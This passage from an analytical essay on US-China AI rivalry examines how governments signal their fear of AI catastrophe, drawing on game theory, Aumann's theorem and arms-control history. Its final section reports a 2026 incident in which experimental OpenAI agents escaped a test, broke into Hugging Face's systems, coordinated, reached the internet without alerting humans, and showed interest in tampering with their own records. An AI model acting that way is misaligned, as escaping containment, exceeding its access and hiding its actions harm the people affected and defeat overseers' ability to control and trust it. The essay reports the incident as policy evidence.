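A third possibility is that Chinese leaders talk about risk because doing so is useful. Abroad, it helps China look responsible. Sylvia Ma, in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (2026), took Xi's presence in Shanghai as a sign that Beijing was making AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. There he announced the World AI Cooperation Organization, with 29 member countries and its headquarters in Shanghai (ul Khaliq, 2026, *China’s Xi calls for ‘secure, controllable’ AI as competition with US grows*). He asked for human control of AI and, in the same passage, objected to governments that stretch the idea of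 national security, a familiar Chinese complaint about American chip controls. The foreign ministry's call to keep AI from "getting out of control" came in September, just after several prominent people in American AI gave their own warnings. At home, "controllable" AI also gives the party a reason to supervise companies and what their models tell people.

Lu connects the change in tone to China's progress. When Chinese models lagged, officials treated the safety of foundation models as a distant problem. Now that the models are close to the frontier, leaders have more reason to show foreign audiences that they have the same concerns. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

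A desire for influence abroad doesn't explain the January speech very well. Xi gave it to the Politburo behind closed doors, and the first public summary left out the words about technology getting out of control. If he had been performing for foreigners, he would have wanted those words included. Party editors can revise a speech before printing it, so he may not have used them in January. But a concern that he raised first at home and only later abroad looks more sincere than one that first appeared at an international conference. The suspicion in the West that the whole campaign is a ploy to slow America down doesn't explain the speech well either.

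A leader can also make political use of a fear he really has. The evidence fits best with a Chinese leadership that has begun to take loss of control seriously, treats it as one risk among many, and is happy to gain influence by talking about it. We can't tell from this whether Xi's estimate of the risk is above the switch point.

### What censorship and translation hide

Chinese officials don't contradict Xi in public, so when they all repeat the same formula, outsiders can't tell whether twenty of them are worried or one is worried and nineteen are obedient. If Xi had decided not to mention loss of control, most of them would probably have stopped talking about it, whatever they believed. We can learn more in Washington, where Trump, members of Congress and the companies disagree in public.

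Yao and Zhang can warn about extreme risks despite censorship because their warnings fit the official line. A Chinese engineer who thought the party itself was driving the country towards disaster could hardly publish that view. One who thought the danger was nonsense would have less reason to say so now that Xi has endorsed the concern.

Translation adds smaller errors, which can make Chinese speakers sound either less or more cautious than they are. In the Shanghai speech, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control. The official English has only "constantly refine" those measures, which loses the link between speed and danger. Elsewhere the English makes him sound more cautious than he was. In the bilingual text of the speech, the Chinese version says that China gives equal weight to development and security, while the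 English version says that it "lays great emphasis on safety and security". The word 安全 (*anquan*) makes this worse, because it means both safety and security. An American who hears "AI safety" may think of a machine with its own aims, when the Chinese speaker meant hackers or leaked data.

### What surveys can add

Surveys avoid some of these problems, though pollsters can't survey China's leaders. In its 2024 *AI Monitor*, the polling company Ipsos asked 23,685 adults in 32 countries whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States. The Chinese respondents took part online and were more urban, educated and prosperous than the general population. This probably raised the figure, but is unlikely to explain a 44-point gap.

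So Xi is warning a public that mostly likes AI, while Trump is reassuring one that mostly doesn't. But the Ipsos question was about everyday products, and someone can like a translation app and still fear superintelligence.

Comparisons of experts are scarcer. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers who took their first degrees in Asia expected this in about 30 years, and those who took them in North America in about 74. The survey is old, Asia isn't only China, and many of the Asian-educated researchers may have been working in America. Still, the result is weak evidence against the idea that powerful AI seems remote to people trained in China. The comparison is only about timing, so it doesn't show whether Chinese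 experts put p higher or lower than American ones.

### The two governments compared

The table sets the Chinese record beside the American one, up to December 2026.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Stated risk | Trump said in September that he had no concerns about extinction, and in November that AI's risks were manageable | Xi says that AI must stay under human control and calls for measures against losing it, but gives no probability |
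| Stated prize | To "win AI" and stay ahead of China | To "win superiority" in AI, supply its own chips and speed up growth |
| Acts at home | A voluntary accord on audits and controls, with no limit on capability | Rules mainly for applications, modest demands on foundation models, guidance on loss of control |
| Acts in the race | Tighter controls on chip exports and on remote access to chips | State support for chips and AI Plus, encouragement of open models |
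| Acts with each other | Agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel, but rejects global regulation | Agreed to the same dialogue and channel, and wants the United Nations to lead on global rules |

The joint work is still modest. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and would warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Both measures would be useful even to governments that weren't worried about AI catastrophe.

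The evidence shows that China's leaders express more worry about AI catastrophe than their rivals do, but the two governments' actions show no clear difference in concern. Neither has limited how capable its companies' AI may become or publicly offered to do so if the other did.

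## Whether a government can show what it believes

Suppose Xi believes the risk of catastrophe is 30%. That would help only if Washington were convinced he believed it, and Washington has reason for doubt, because a Chinese government that saw almost no danger might give the same speeches.

### Why a government might misstate its fear

In the base model, every state gains if its rival holds back. The gain is 1 + 8p if the state also holds back and 1 − p if it races. For a government that puts the risk, p, at 5%, the gains are 1.4 and 0.95. So even a government that plans to race has a motive to say it will hold back, as it would in an arms race.

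The game theorist Robert Aumann made this argument about the stag hunt in 1990. In his example, two players get 9 each if they cooperate and 7 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. Suppose they promise each other to cooperate. A player who secretly plans to break the promise still prefers a partner who keeps it, because 8 is better than 7. Honest and dishonest players would make the same promise, so Aumann concluded that it tells the listener nothing. (Baliga and Sjöström's exception, in which some types openly call themselves hawks, needs committed racers to be rare.)

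A government may also want to look calmer than it is, because a rival that is willing to pay for restraint will pay more to a government that seems happy to race. The two motives together can make a statement almost impossible to interpret. Suppose the United States puts the risk at 30% and believes whatever China says about its own fears. If China claims to be worried, the United States holds back on trust. If China claims to be unworried, the United States either pays it 0.6 for restraint that inspectors can check, or gives up and races. What China should say depends on how likely it thinks the payment is:

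| Chance that the United States pays | If China really puts the risk at 5%, it claims to be | If China really puts the risk at 30%, it claims to be |
|---|---|---|
| Below 82% | worried | worried |
| 82% to 90% | worried | unworried |
| Above 90% | unworried | unworried |

If China puts the risk at 5%, it can claim to be worried, race alone and get 0.5. If it puts the risk at 30%, the same claim leads to mutual restraint, worth 0. Claiming to be unworried brings 0.6 if the payment comes. If it doesn't, both states race, which is worth −0.45 to China at 5% and −2.7 at 30%. No row of the table has China telling the truth at both risk estimates, and in the middle row it would lie at both. An American government that worked this out would stop believing what China said about the risk.

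### What makes a signal informative

An act is strong evidence that a government is worried about AI catastrophe if worried governments are much more likely to perform it than unworried ones. Suppose Washington initially puts the chance that Beijing is worried at 30%. If 80% of worried governments and 60% of unworried ones would give speeches about losing control of AI, a speech raises that chance only to 36%. If 40% of worried governments but only 5% of unworried ones would accept a painful limit on their own AI, accepting one raises it to 77%. An American government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% needs to be 63% sure that Beijing is worried before it will hold back, so the limit might persuade it but the speech wouldn't.

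A government can show what it believes through a costly signal, an act that a state with the other belief would lose too much by copying. Suppose, in the base model, that the United States will race unless China gives up something valuable to convince it that China is worried. A China that puts the risk at 30% would give up as much as 2.7 to escape a mutual race. A China that puts the risk at 5% would give up no more than 0.95, the difference between its payoffs from racing alone and from a mutual race. A sacrifice between those two figures would therefore show the United States that China puts the risk at 30%.

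In general, a government that puts the risk of catastrophe at p would give up as much as 9p to be believed if it is worried, and as much as 1 − p if it is not. No unworried government would give up more than 1, the full value of victory, so giving up more than that would prove that a government is worried. But a worried government would do this only if it put the risk above about 11%. A government that puts the risk at 10.5% is sincerely worried but can't prove it.

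The more governments fear defeat, the more one must give up to show that it is worried about catastrophe. If losing were as bad as catastrophe, an unworried government might give up almost 5 to get its rival out of the race. Only a government that put the risk above 20% would be willing to give up more.

### Acts that an unworried government would avoid

Few governments could throw away something worth as much as victory in an AI race. A more realistic approach is to look for acts that would hurt an unworried government more than a worried one.

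Slowing a state-backed project is one way a government can show that it believes the risk is high, because victory is worth less to a government that expects to lose control of what it wins. When both states race, each ten-percentage-point drop in the chance of winning lowers a government's expected payoff by 0.19 if it puts the risk at 5%, and by 0.14 if it puts the risk at 30%. This difference is small, so a short pause proves little. Cancelling a data centre would be more convincing than pausing a training run, which engineers can restart the next day. Even then, the rival may find another explanation. American officials could attribute a Chinese slowdown to a shortage of chips, and Chinese officials could attribute an American one to a shortage of money or electricity.

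Sharing safety research separates the two types better. Suppose a government has found a method that would halve the chance that its rival's AI escapes control, and the rival wins half the time. The government would suffer from the rival's accident too, so giving the method away is worth 0.6 to it if it puts the risk at 30%, but only 0.1 if it puts the risk at 5%. If sharing the method meant giving up a commercial or military advantage worth 0.3, only the government that sees the higher risk would share it.

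A government can show that it is worried about AI by sharing methods that make AI safer, but not by publishing findings that only show AI is dangerous. An unworried government would also publish such findings if they might slow its rival down. However, some methods of controlling AI also make it more useful, so even a worried government might keep them secret for fear of speeding up the race.

When a government discloses its own AI accidents, it is harder to tell what it believes. Disclosure embarrasses the companies involved and may reveal weaknesses to hackers. A worried government might accept these harms to keep the same failure from happening elsewhere. But an unworried government also has a reason to report an accident that its rival could mistake for an attack. A disclosure is most informative when the rival would never have learned of the accident otherwise, such as when a model deceived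 its testers inside a closed laboratory. Such a disclosure would also suggest that the government doubts its own engineers, which matters because a government that fears only its rival's AI will still race.

A binding domestic law can be a strong signal if it limits how capable AI may become. An American law is public, courts can enforce it, and a later Congress would have to vote to repeal it. Beijing would still have to work out why it passed, since members of Congress may have supported it because of concerns about jobs or electricity. In China, the party could waive its own rules without telling anyone, so foreign officials would probably want inspections before they trusted those rules. Either country could exempt its armed forces, and a government that was not worried about catastrophe would probably do so, because it could then keep racing in secret while publicly restraining its companies.

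### Signalling games about what a winner would do

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) analyse the related problem of how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. By "restraint" they mean not using overwhelming power, rather than not building advanced AI. Their signalling games are therefore about what a country intends to do once it has that power, not what it believes about risk.

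In each game, country A is on its way to overwhelming power. It is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. It sends a signal by accepting a cost, and country B then decides whether to attack before it is too late. An attack hurts both of them, but B would rather fight than let A dominate it. If B waits, A gets its power and decides whether to use it. The four games differ in when A pays:

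- With a sunk cost, it pays at once, whatever it does later.
- With an installment cost, it pays later, whatever it does.
- If it ties its hands, it pays only if it breaks its promise.
- With a reducible cost, it pays at once and gets the money back if it keeps its promise.

The first two kinds of cost cannot reveal A's intentions. Suppose A would lose 2 from war, and an aggressive A would gain 10 from domination. A restrained A would give up at most 2 to avoid the war. An aggressive A would give up as much as 12, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate. It can therefore copy any signal that a restrained A would send.

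This result mostly doesn't apply to beliefs about risk. In the base model, a very worried government gains more from being believed than an unworried one does, because it expects a mutual race to be much worse. Patell and Guest's problem arises only for governments just above the switch point, because an unworried government would give up more to be believed than they would.

The other two kinds of cost can keep the peace, usually without revealing A's type. If A would lose at least 10 by breaking the promise, even an aggressive A has no reason to break it. Both types make the promise, so B learns nothing about which one it faces, but it no longer needs to know. The two types would behave differently only if an aggressive A preferred an immediate war to leaving its power unused.

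That result does transfer. In the base model, a penalty for racing alone deters a government as well as an equal payment for restraint. A penalty of more than 1 would deter any government, even one that saw no danger. Washington and Beijing could then both hold back without knowing each other's estimates.

Patell and Guest doubt that anyone could collect the penalty from a country that had already won. It might be too strong to punish, and so rich that a fine that looks enormous today would seem trivial. In one of their more speculative proposals, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. This might work better for a promise not to race than for a promise not to dominate, because the host could act before anybody had won. Patell and Guest think the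 United States is very unlikely to accept arrangements like this today.

They also point out that a government can change after it has sent a signal. If B would lose 2 from war and 10 from domination, it should attack once it sees more than a 20% chance that a restrained A will turn aggressive. Beliefs about AI can also change, for example after an election or after a breakthrough that makes victory look close. But a rival that is very worried about an AI catastrophe needs less trust to hold back.

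For this reason Patell and Guest see some value in regular diplomacy, even though private assurances are cheap talk. A government that meets its rival every few months can renew its assurances and is more likely to notice when the rival's aims have changed. The two could also use the meetings to negotiate steps that require more sacrifice than giving assurances does.

### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

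American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. Neither side could learn from these complaints how likely the other thought a catastrophe was.

That November, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was worth making, but a government unworried about AI catastrophe could make it just as easily, because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war without permission and the statement didn't limit anyone's AI research.

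The next official talks came in September 2026, when the two countries held a first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired it, as the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

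The United States and China used different names for their AI talks. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, announced a "dialogue on artificial intelligence" about risks and benefits, with the next round in November (*Urgent*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". But two months later, the Chinese outlet Caixin still called the talks the China-US artificial intelligence dialogue when it published Gilad Abiri's (2026) column on what they should cover next.

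Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name is probably not an admission that both governments are worried about machines smarter than people. Bessent's description of the agenda was more helpful. He expected the two sides to compare their tests of advanced models and share ways of keeping human judgment in command, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also wanted no illusions about how much the two countries disagree.

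The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

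This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI in its account of the meeting, but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same report raises the question of whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could simply approve a whole operation. If one approval is enough, an army would give up almost nothing by keeping the promise.

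United Daily News reported that the two sides had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. Abiri, writing on the 24th, still expected the meeting that month and suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. It is unclear whether the meeting took place.

A meeting by itself would show little about how much risk either side sees, since even unworried governments want to avoid misunderstandings. The incident channel could reveal more, depending on how the two governments use it. A country that reported only accidents its rival had already noticed would be protecting itself from blame. If it reported serious failures it could have hidden, the rival would have better evidence that the country was worried.

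The link to trade may make each government's fears harder to read. He and Bessent also negotiate over tariffs, and their governments are fighting over chips and rare minerals. A negotiator from either country who sounds frightened of AI may lose the chance to ask for something in return for restraint. But if the two governments wanted to trade restraint for something else, these officials would be well placed to arrange it.

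### What unofficial talks can add

Experts can say things that governments can't. The Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held talks between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security since 2019. The International Dialogues on AI Safety hold similar talks for scientists. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that experts at a Brookings discussion in October 2026 looked for practical ways to conduct the new official dialogue.

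These meetings let each side hear arguments that the other hasn't approved as policy, but neither government has to stand behind those arguments. If a Chinese scientist calls for a ban on AI that improves itself, Beijing can let the idea circulate without accepting it, and Americans can't tell whether the scientist is speaking for anyone in power. An unofficial proposal would be better evidence of a government's beliefs if the government later adopted it and had to give something up to do so.

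Experts may be more useful for agreeing on what words mean. Xiao, of the Tsinghua center, recommends talks on terminology and how each country classifies risks. If both sides knew whether "loss of control" meant a faulty factory robot or an AI that nobody could switch off, they would misunderstand each other's stated fears less often, even if they couldn't tell which ones were sincere.

### The suspicion that safety talk is a trick

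Each government can reasonably suspect that the other talks about safety to slow it down, since a state that isn't worried about catastrophe would gain by doing so.

The public evidence of this suspicion is usually indirect. Xiao writes that trust is so low that even well-intentioned proposals can look like moves in the competition. She adds that talk of a race encourages officials to see precautions as attacks and makes it hard for them to propose cooperation without seeming to give up an advantage. She doesn't accuse Washington of exaggerating the danger.

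China's official complaints are about chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times. TechRadar reports that Bessent argues American laboratories have to keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. A Chinese official who considered the restrictions alongside Bessent's argument might conclude that Washington fears China's AI but not its own.

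American suspicion starts from the fear that China would keep developing AI while the United States paused, which is the reason Vance and Johnson have given for not stopping. To those who fear this, Xi's appeals for human control can look like an attempt to get Americans to restrict their own development. Xi has done little to ease that fear, because he has not offered to limit China's most advanced systems.

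Chip controls are poor evidence of what Washington believes about catastrophe. A worried American government might want them to buy time for safety research, but an unworried one would also want them, to win the AI race. The same is true of any safety measure that slows only the other side. To show that it fears catastrophe, a government would have to accept a limit that also slowed its own projects and that its rival could check.

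Xiao thinks a grand bargain is unrealistic at this level of trust and proposes small steps instead, including exchanges between technical experts on how to evaluate AI for safety. A government that isn't worried about catastrophe could take these steps too, so taking them would reveal little about what a government believes. But they could make later signals easier to interpret, because inspectors who already knew how the other country tests and trains its models could better tell a real slowdown from a staged one.

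## Whether rival beliefs about a danger converge

A government that shows how dangerous it believes AI is may also change its rival's view. If Washington became sure that Beijing put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, American officials would want to know what Chinese officials had seen that they hadn't. A government that wasn't worried might then become worried without being paid or threatened.

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their estimates of a probability are common knowledge, then those estimates must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Having the same prior means that they would give the same probability if neither had any private evidence. Common knowledge means that both know the estimates, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

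The proof is short. If a person's estimate is common knowledge, that person would have reached the same estimate from any evidence consistent with the pair's common knowledge. The estimate must therefore equal the probability that follows from the common knowledge alone, which is the same for both people.

Aumann gives the example of a coin that may be biased. Two people start out thinking every degree of bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. The one who gets heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the one who gets tails puts it at 1/3. Once they tell each other their estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

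Agreeing is harder if neither person knows how often the other has tossed the coin, because three heads in four tosses also gives an estimate of 2/3, and one head in four also gives 1/3. If both tossed four times, their combined evidence gives 1/2. If the person at 1/3 tossed only once and the other tossed four times, it gives 4/7. They have to keep exchanging revised estimates, and Aumann's result implies that they will stop only when the estimates are equal. Two governments that announced risks of 5% and 30% would have the same difficulty, because neither could tell from the other's figure how much evidence it was based on.

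Rival states can know each other's estimates of a risk and still disagree, as Aumann's counterexample shows when applied to AI. Suppose four possibilities, A, B, C and D, are equally likely, and a race ends in catastrophe in A and D. American tests show only whether the truth is in the first pair (A or B) or the second (C or D). Chinese tests show only whether it is D. If the truth is A, the United States knows that it is A or B and puts the risk at 1/2. China knows that it isn't D and puts the risk at 1/3. Each can work out the other's figure, yet they still disagree. This is possible because China thinks the truth may be C, and in that case the United States wouldn't know whether China's figure was 1/3 or 1.

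Now China announces its figure, so everyone knows that the truth isn't D. The United States repeats its estimate of the risk, 1/2. This time the estimate is informative, because it would have fallen to zero if the truth were C. China concludes that the truth is A or B and moves its own estimate to 1/2.

All this requires the two sides to believe each other. Governments have reasons to misstate how afraid they are, so an announcement like China's might change nothing.

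### Why governments might go on disagreeing

If two governments keep disagreeing in public, at least one of Aumann's conditions must have failed. One possibility is that a government has classified test results that it hasn't shared, or that its rival doesn't trust. Sharing evidence can resolve this, and raw results work better than an estimate alone because the rival's own scientists can check them.

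The two governments may also have started from different priors. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann thought his own theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the two governments have no record of past cases on which to base a common prior.

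Shared evidence does less to close this kind of gap. Suppose both governments see the same evidence, and agree that it is either 2 or 10 times as likely if a race would end in catastrophe as if it wouldn't:

| Perceived risk before | After evidence with a ratio of 2 | After evidence with a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 34% |
| 30% | 46% | 81% |

The governments that began at 5% and 30% move further apart in both columns, although they reason in the same way from the same facts. But they don't need to agree, as long as both end up above the base model's switch point of 10%. The stronger evidence puts both far above it, even though they are then 47 points apart. The weaker evidence leaves the government that began at 5% just below it.

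A government may also believe what it would like to be true. Aumann reports the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit their earlier ideas. Sharing more evidence won't correct such a belief if officials discount whatever they receive. Reducing what they would lose by changing their minds may help more.

A Tsinghua University scholar argues in Inquirer's *AI’s greatest risk* (2025) that governments and companies now compete over how to define the risk from AI. The scholar says American talk of existential risk makes Silicon Valley companies look essential to controlling AI, while China's talk of safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. In this view, each side chooses its story about the danger before looking for a technical threat to support it. The column first appeared in *China Daily*, a state newspaper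 with an interest in promoting the Chinese story. Its argument also explains what governments choose to emphasise better than what they privately believe.

In principle, we can tell motivated belief from honest disagreement by watching what changes a government's mind. Evidence should persuade a government that honestly doubts the danger, while one with a motive to doubt may come to believe in the danger only when it has less to lose by admitting it. In practice, the evidence and the payoffs often change together, as they did in several older disputes between rival governments.

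### Missile defence

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that a nuclear war would ruin them both, but disagreed about whether missile defences made such a war more likely. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, thought anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems would accelerate the arms race, because if one side could shoot down missiles, the other would build more, and both would spend a fortune without becoming safer.

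The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, knew this argument before he met McNamara. Notes in the National Security Archive (1967) record him telling British ministers in London in February 1967 that he fully understood that defences on one side stimulated offensive weapons on the other. But he thought mankind could live in peace if every country could perfect its defences. He was appalled by the American point that offensive missiles were cheaper, and asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He also expected any money saved on defences to go into offensive missiles.

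President Lyndon Johnson took McNamara to his summit with Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June. There McNamara explained to Kosygin, whom the National Security Archive (2021) describes as "bemused", why missile defences were destabilising. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* reports that Kosygin said he would agree only if the two countries considered offensive and defensive weapons together. McNamara replied that he had meant both. Two days later, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin still objected that the Americans wanted to discuss only defences. He added that talks about cutting military budgets would be academic while the Vietnam War continued.

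Some of this was misunderstanding, which better communication can clear up. That August the Soviet ambassador to Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, discussed it with an American diplomat in Moscow, whose letter is also in the National Security Archive (1967). Dobrynin thought it had been a mistake to have McNamara speak in front of so many people, and said that McNamara's private talk with him had been much more convincing. But he also said that opponents of an agreement, whom the American took to be the Soviet military, could raise technical arguments that no diplomat could answer.

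Soviet leaders delayed arms talks by linking them to Vietnam and the Middle East. In August 1968, Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia just before formal talks were to be announced, according to the Office of the Historian. Yet when the Nixon administration proposed very low limits on missile defence in April 1970, Moscow accepted the principle immediately. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two missile defence sites, which the two countries later reduced to one each.

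Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, attributes the treaty to the spread of an idea. He describes American arms control experts as an epistemic community, a network of people whom policymakers recognise as authorities on a subject. These experts developed the theory, the American government chose it as the basis for negotiation, and it spread to the Soviet Union. American and Soviet scientists had been meeting at the Pugwash conferences since 1957, so the idea could reach Moscow regardless of what Kosygin heard over lunch.

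*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) gives more weight to what people in Washington hoped to gain. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics would win a race in missile defence, and wanted twelve sites. In August 1969 the first phase survived in the Senate only because the vice president broke a tie. Seeing that Congress wouldn't pay for the rest, Laird and Packard began to favour strict limits, which would hold the Soviets to whatever Congress would fund. When Congress later seemed more willing to pay, they asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. Their position shifted with the payoff from a treaty, without any change in their belief in missile defence.

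Soviet motives are harder to establish because historians have few of the documents. Moscow may have come to accept McNamara's argument, or it may have feared losing an expensive race against American computers and radars. Either would explain why it accepted low limits so quickly in 1970.

American officials who disagreed about missile defence supported the same treaty for different reasons. The State Department thought the treaty would ban a destabilising weapon. Laird's allies thought they were buying time, and made sure the treaty allowed further research and gave each side a right to withdraw, which the United States used in 2002. A treaty can therefore last for decades without a shared belief about the danger, as long as each party still has its own reason to keep it.

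The dispute was about the usefulness and side effects of one weapon, and both governments accepted that nuclear war would be a catastrophe. With AI, governments disagree about the risk of catastrophe itself. Even if Kosygin really was persuaded, his change of position is therefore limited evidence that an unworried government would come to fear a new kind of catastrophe.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks. The main military argument for this was that the weapons were of little use. Germs act slowly, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Effective germ weapons would also have been cheap enough to help weaker countries catch up. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then sponsored a convention that banned the weapons.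 It opened for signature in 1972 and provided for no routine inspections.

The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its own programme. Leading biologists had told it that genetic engineering would make new biological weapons possible, so it saw more military value in them just as the United States was giving them up. It set up a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat until Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

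Many people in the Soviet programme believed the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he had believed this until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons programme. The FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false information about secret weapons research, which may have encouraged the belief.

The United States had sent what looks like a costly signal by destroying its stocks and converting part of its main laboratory, at Fort Detrick, to cancer research. But a suspicious Soviet official could dismiss this as a cover story, and the convention gave him no way to check. Alibek's change of mind suggests that inspections could have resolved some of the disagreement.

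They might not have ended the programme. Its scientists and generals owed their budgets to the American threat, so they had a motive to believe in it. Some Soviet leaders might also have wanted the weapons even if certain of American restraint. Historians can't easily tell whether fear of American cheating caused the programme or served as its excuse.

Nixon gave up biological weapons because he didn't value them, not because he feared a catastrophe that would ruin both countries. In the base model, a lower value of winning also reduces the switch point. A state worried about superintelligence could therefore argue to its rival that a system nobody can control would win nothing for the government that built it. The Soviet case suggests, though, that a rival may hear the argument, sign the treaty and still conclude that its own scientists can do better.

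### The ozone layer

Ozone is a closer parallel, because governments disagreed about how likely a shared danger was. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The European Community thought the danger less certain and took weaker measures. When negotiations began in December 1986, the Americans wanted to phase out nearly all CFCs, while the Community wanted little more than a freeze on production.

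Part of the gap closed because scientists shared evidence. British researchers had reported in 1985 that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. In April 1987 experts from several countries met in Würzburg to compare their computer models, and found that the models predicted largely similar effects from continued growth in CFCs. They shared their calculations as well as their estimates, so each side could see how the other had reached its figure.

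Governments signed the Montreal Protocol that September, before anyone had proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The negotiators agreed to the cuts as a precaution, although they still assessed the danger differently.

Payoffs explain much of the rest. European companies exported a lot of CFCs, which gave their governments a reason to doubt the danger. American companies expected regulation at home anyway and wanted their European competitors to face the same limits. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The Protocol also banned members from trading CFCs with countries that stayed outside, so a government that doubted the science still had a reason to join. A large enough penalty of this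 kind would also deter an unworried state in the base model.

In March 1988 an international panel of scientists confirmed that ozone was declining over much of the world, and within weeks DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely. Stronger evidence and better substitutes arrived together, so we can't say exactly how much each contributed. Still, European governments became more willing to accept the danger as avoiding it became cheaper, which is what we would expect if motivated belief had been part of the problem.

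Refrigerators work about as well with the chemicals DuPont developed to replace CFCs, but no known substitute would safely give a government the military power it expects from superintelligence. A treaty that let countries use weaker AI systems for medicine and industry would preserve some of the benefits. That might satisfy a government that mainly wants economic growth, but not one that wants to dominate its rivals.

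### Whether fear of AI was already rising

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, published two months before the incidents of summer 2026, presents evidence that people increasingly fear uncontrolled AI. Roussel and colleagues conclude that restraint may be closer to being in states' interest than most people assume. Their evidence includes:

- the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the statement on extinction risk two months later;
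- a YouGov poll from 2023 in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end humanity, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans saw a risk to humanity;
- Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, the Bletchley summit the following month, and the government safety institutes that followed in 2023 and 2024.

This is good evidence that concern about AI had become respectable in Western politics, but weaker evidence that concern is rising, because a single poll measures it at only one point in time. Trump has also reversed some of the institutional changes. He revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his administration later removed the word "safety" from the name of the American institute.

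Very few of the signatures, polls and laws cited as evidence come from China, although it was one of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration. Average concern around the world could rise a long way without changing the game between the United States and China, because in the base model restraint requires both of their governments to be above the switch point.

### What the summer of 2026 changed

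In July, experimental agents from OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* describes about 1,200 agents, some of which found ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet. None alerted a human, and at least a fifth were interested in tampering with their own records. Independent investigators and OpenAI each published a report on 26 August, both with Chinese translations, so officials in Washington and Beijing could read much the same evidence.

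By June, Xi and Premier Li Qiang had both warned of loss of control over AI. Xi gave his Shanghai speech on 17 July, four days before OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible for the incident. The incident therefore can't have started the shift in Beijing's language, though it might have strengthened it.

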